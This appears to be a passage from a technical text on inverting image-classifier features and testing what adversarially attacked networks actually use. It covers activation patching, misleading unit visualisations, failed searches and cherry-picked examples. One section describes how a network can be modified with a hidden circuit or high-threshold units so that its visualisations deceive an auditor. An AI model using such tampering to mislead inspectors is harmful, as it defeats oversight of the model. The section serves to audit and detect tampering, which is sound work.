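Inversion recovers what can be reconstructed from a layer, but later layers may leave much of it unused. Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network is an unusually clear example, because we know exactly which of its final numbers determine the classification. They trained one on handwritten digits, then trained a separate classifier on the final numbers that the network does not use to classify. The separate classifier got 0.34% of the test digits wrong, compared with 0.39% for the network itself. Inverting all the final numbers would return the exact image, but the image would not show that the network's answer depended on only ten of them.

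In another experiment, they added a single pixel near the left border of each training image, and the pixel's position identified the digit. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training images, but its error was 73.8% on test images without the extra pixel, although the digits were as clear as before. A smoothness penalty would tend to erase an isolated pixel and keep the digit, so an inversion of this network could show the digit, which the network mostly ignored, without the pixel it relied on.

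Both mistakes are possible with an attacked image. A gibbon-like face in the inversion may come from channels that hardly affect the scores. The inversion can also look almost unchanged even though the features have lost much of their usable content, as the captioning results showed.

To test use directly, one can replace some of the attacked features with clean ones and let the rest of the network continue from there. Researchers who study language models call this activation patching. For an attacked panda, the test has five steps:

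1. Run the clean and attacked images through the network and record both sets of features at the chosen layer.
2. Select a group of channels or positions, such as those whose inversion shows the gibbon.
3. Restore the clean values in that group, leave the other attacked values as they are, and compute the class scores from the result.
4. Measure m, the panda score minus the gibbon score, and calculate how much of the attack's effect has disappeared.
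5. Repeat this with random groups of the same size, preferably groups that the attack changed by a similar amount.

The calculation in step 4 is

recovery = (m_patched − m_attacked) / (m_clean − m_attacked).

Suppose m is 10 for the clean image, −6 for the attacked one and 2 after the replacement. The replacement then recovers 8 of the 16 points lost, or 50%. If random groups recover only 5%, the later layers were evidently using the selected group.

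Replacing the whole layer would be uninformative, because everything above it would receive clean input and recovery would always be 100%. In a residual network, where some connections skip layers, the replacement should happen where all branches have rejoined, because attacked features can otherwise bypass it.

The reverse test inserts the group's attacked values into the clean image's features. If this changes the label to "gibbon", the group is enough to produce the attack's effect. The two tests can disagree when the evidence is redundant. If each of two groups is enough to produce "gibbon", restoring the clean values in only one changes little, so a low recovery doesn't prove that the network ignores that group. A mixture of clean and attacked values may also be a pattern that no image produces, so it is safer to try several groups than to rely on one dramatic result.

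Kim, Lee and Ro's experiment also removed groups of channels, but it set them to zero and used the correct label to choose them. Restoring the channels' clean values avoids the difficulty with zeroing, and choosing the group from inversions of other images would avoid relying on the correct label.

### Units that respond without their usual object

If photographs of birds strongly activate a unit, it looks like a bird detector, and an inversion is likely to turn its activity into something like a bird. But an attack can activate the same unit in an image with no bird. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, studied this with 500,000 adversarial images. They altered each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs ten times, towards the ten classes to which AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together assigned the lowest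 probability.

For each unit, researchers collected the 1% of real photographs and the 1% of adversarial images that activated it most. One unit in VGG-16's last pooling layer responded to birds' heads in the real photographs. The adversarial images that activated it most showed various objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds. Adversarial images made from photographs of birds did not activate it.

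Dong and colleagues found the same pattern across the convolutional layers of all three networks when they compared the classes of the real photographs that activated a unit with the original and target classes of the adversarial images that did. In more specialised units, the adversarial images' target classes matched the photographs' classes more closely, while their original classes matched less. They conclude that such units don't truly detect objects or parts. A 2019 paper with the same title, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, reports the same mismatch.

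The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. The attack raises the target class's score, so images altered to be classified as "bird" are the most likely to activate bird-related units, and the study selected the strongest responses. These responses don't show that a typical attack reproduces the full pattern of activity that a real bird would cause.

Distances measured over the whole last convolutional layer are more moderate. The table gives their averages over all the adversarial images, relative to the typical distance between two real photographs of the original class (first row) and between real photographs of the original and target classes (second row).

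| Relative distance from the attacked image | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To photographs of its original class | 1.07 | 1.26 | 1.34 |
| To photographs of its target class | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The attack moved the features away from the original class and some way towards the target class. To judge whether a ratio of 0.73 means they are close to the target, we would need the same ratio for real photographs of that class. Their ratio would also be below 1 if the layer groups images by class at all.

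Ganeshan and colleagues inverted the same VGG-16 layer after a label attack towards the least likely class, and the picture looked almost unchanged. The two studies used different attacks, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a few specialised units can respond to the target while inverting the whole layer still reconstructs the source. Checking the most affected units separately is therefore useful. A bird in an inversion is better described as activity that birds normally cause than as a bird the network has detected.

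### Networks that someone has modified

Visualisations can also mislead because someone has tampered with the network. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this in two ways for activation maximisation.

A small circuit added to Inception-V1 can make a unit's visualisation misleading. The circuit includes a classifier trained to distinguish natural photographs from the synthetic images that arise during visualisation. It passes on the response of, say, a feather unit when the input is a photograph, and that of a doughnut unit when the input is synthetic. The visualisation then shows a doughnut, although the modified unit responds to feathers in ordinary use. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time, and manipulating all the visualisations in the last layer reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

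The other method needs no such classifier. It adds units to a ResNet-50 layer and sets their threshold so high that no natural image activates them. Activation maximisation drives activity far above natural levels, so it switches these units on, and they then determine the picture. With the units added, all 512 channels in the layer gave nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change.

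Both methods require changing the network, so someone who can only perturb an image cannot use them. They matter when an auditor inspects a network supplied by someone else. Geirhos and colleagues tested only activation maximisation, so we have to infer from how the methods work whether inversion would be vulnerable too.

The added classifier could plausibly mislead an inversion. The target features would come from a photograph and pass through the feather route, but the trial images would start as noise and pass through the doughnut route. To match a strong feather response, the search would have to produce an image of a doughnut. The high-threshold units should be less of a problem, since inversion matches the activation levels of an actual image instead of maximizing them. These units might still switch on during the search, or if an attack had produced unusually high activations.

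Inversion can also be checked in a way that activation maximisation can't, because the correct result for a clean photograph is known. If inverting clean photographs of feathers produces images of doughnuts, something is wrong with the network or the search. A more sophisticated modification to the network might affect only certain images, so this check can reveal tampering but can't rule it out.

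Geirhos and colleagues measured how similarly visualisations and natural images activate each layer of unmodified networks. On their scale, 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes, and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. Through the first two-thirds of Inception-V1, visualisations of a class scored about 0 against photographs of that class, and the score rose only in the last third.

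A reconstruction from FC7 has to match the attacked image at FC7 and above, but its features in the layers below can be quite different. For example, an attacked panda image may produce gibbon-like FC7 features from panda-like Conv3 features, as in the FC7 attacks on CaffeNet, while its reconstruction produces them from gibbon-like Conv3 features. The reconstruction then represents FC7 fairly but is misleading about how the attack changed it. Comparing the two images' activations at the earlier layers would reveal the difference.

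Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing which inputs give a function its highest and lowest values is not enough to predict its other values without already knowing a great deal about the function. The proof doesn't apply directly to inversion, which matches thousands of values for a particular image, but their practical advice does. They recommend using visualisations to explore hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always combining them with other methods.

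### Searches that fail

The inversion of an adversarial image depends on two searches, one for the perturbation and one for the reconstruction, and either can stop too early. When Sabour and colleagues replaced their feature-matching attack with a single gradient step, the features were less typical of the guide's neighbourhood. An inversion that shows a mixture of source and guide might therefore result from a weak attack rather than a layer whose features are hard to copy. The distance ratio helps distinguish these causes, especially if it keeps falling when the attack runs longer.

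During inversion, a ReLU can block the search. Its derivative is zero for negative inputs, so a unit that is off in the trial image contributes no gradient to switch it on, even if it should be strongly active. Searches that start from noise begin with many such units. Feather and colleagues found it hard to match features taken directly after a ReLU until they changed the derivative to 1 for all inputs, for that ReLU only.

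The smoothness penalty can also prevent a match. With the strongest weight tested, only two of 400 reconstructions from AlexNet's first ReLU met the criteria for a match. With a prior and the default step size, pictures stayed greyer than expected, which prompted a test with an initial step 16 times as large. The same settings could also cause a washed-out reconstruction of an attacked image.

Their criteria are a good model for reporting, because they applied them to every picture and discarded those that failed. The match had to be better on three measures than for any of a million random pairs of training images, and the network had to put the reconstruction and the photograph in the same category. These criteria are a minimum for attacked images, because the error must also be small compared with the attacked image's distance from its guide.

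However, failed searches don't explain most of the strange pictures. The features of the late-layer metamers usually had a correlation close to 1 with those of the photographs, and the remaining differences in how well the features matched did not predict which pictures people could recognise.

### Hand-picked pictures and viewers who know the target

If one inversion in ten happens to look somewhat like the target, the chance of finding at least one such inversion among 20 attacked images is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Trying several layers, penalty weights and starting images for each attack raises the chance further. This matters because the main studies show few inversions of attacked images: six source–guide pairs, one photograph per network and two detector images. A random selection, or the clearest and least clear results side by side, would give readers a better idea of what is typical.

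Feather and colleagues looked at examples informally before each of their experiments. The largest effects were obvious, but the photographs varied so much that the researchers couldn't reliably predict the results, and they came to regard controlled experiments as essential. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a single metamer, so nobody could recognise a distorted dog by remembering the clear one. In a study of attacks, a viewer who has just seen the guide can rely on memory in this way.

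Even viewers who don't know the target can appear to recognise more than they do. Feather and colleagues warn that having people choose from 16 categories inflates their performance, because they can score above chance on severely distorted pictures. If a blurred outline suggests only that the object is one of four animals, guessing among those four gives 25% correct, four times the chance rate, even if no one can identify the animal. The "nothing recognisable" option suggested earlier reduces this problem, and asking people to name the object without a list avoids it.

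Some support for the guide-like pictures comes from measurements that don't involve a viewer. The agreement between nearest neighbours described earlier also held in VGG CNN-S, another network of that period, where 84% of attacked images shared all three nearest neighbours with their guides. Sabour and colleagues also ranked each attacked image and each guide against other images of the same class by average distance to its three nearest neighbours. In CaffeNet, the median difference between the two ranks was about 6 percentile points, though the largest was 65.

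Viewers' expectations can't have produced these figures, so viewers are unlikely to be imagining the resemblance between the FC7 inversions and the guide image. This argument is much weaker for Conv3, where the inversions show a mixture and viewers can more easily see what they expect. The neighbour comparison covers only layers near the output.
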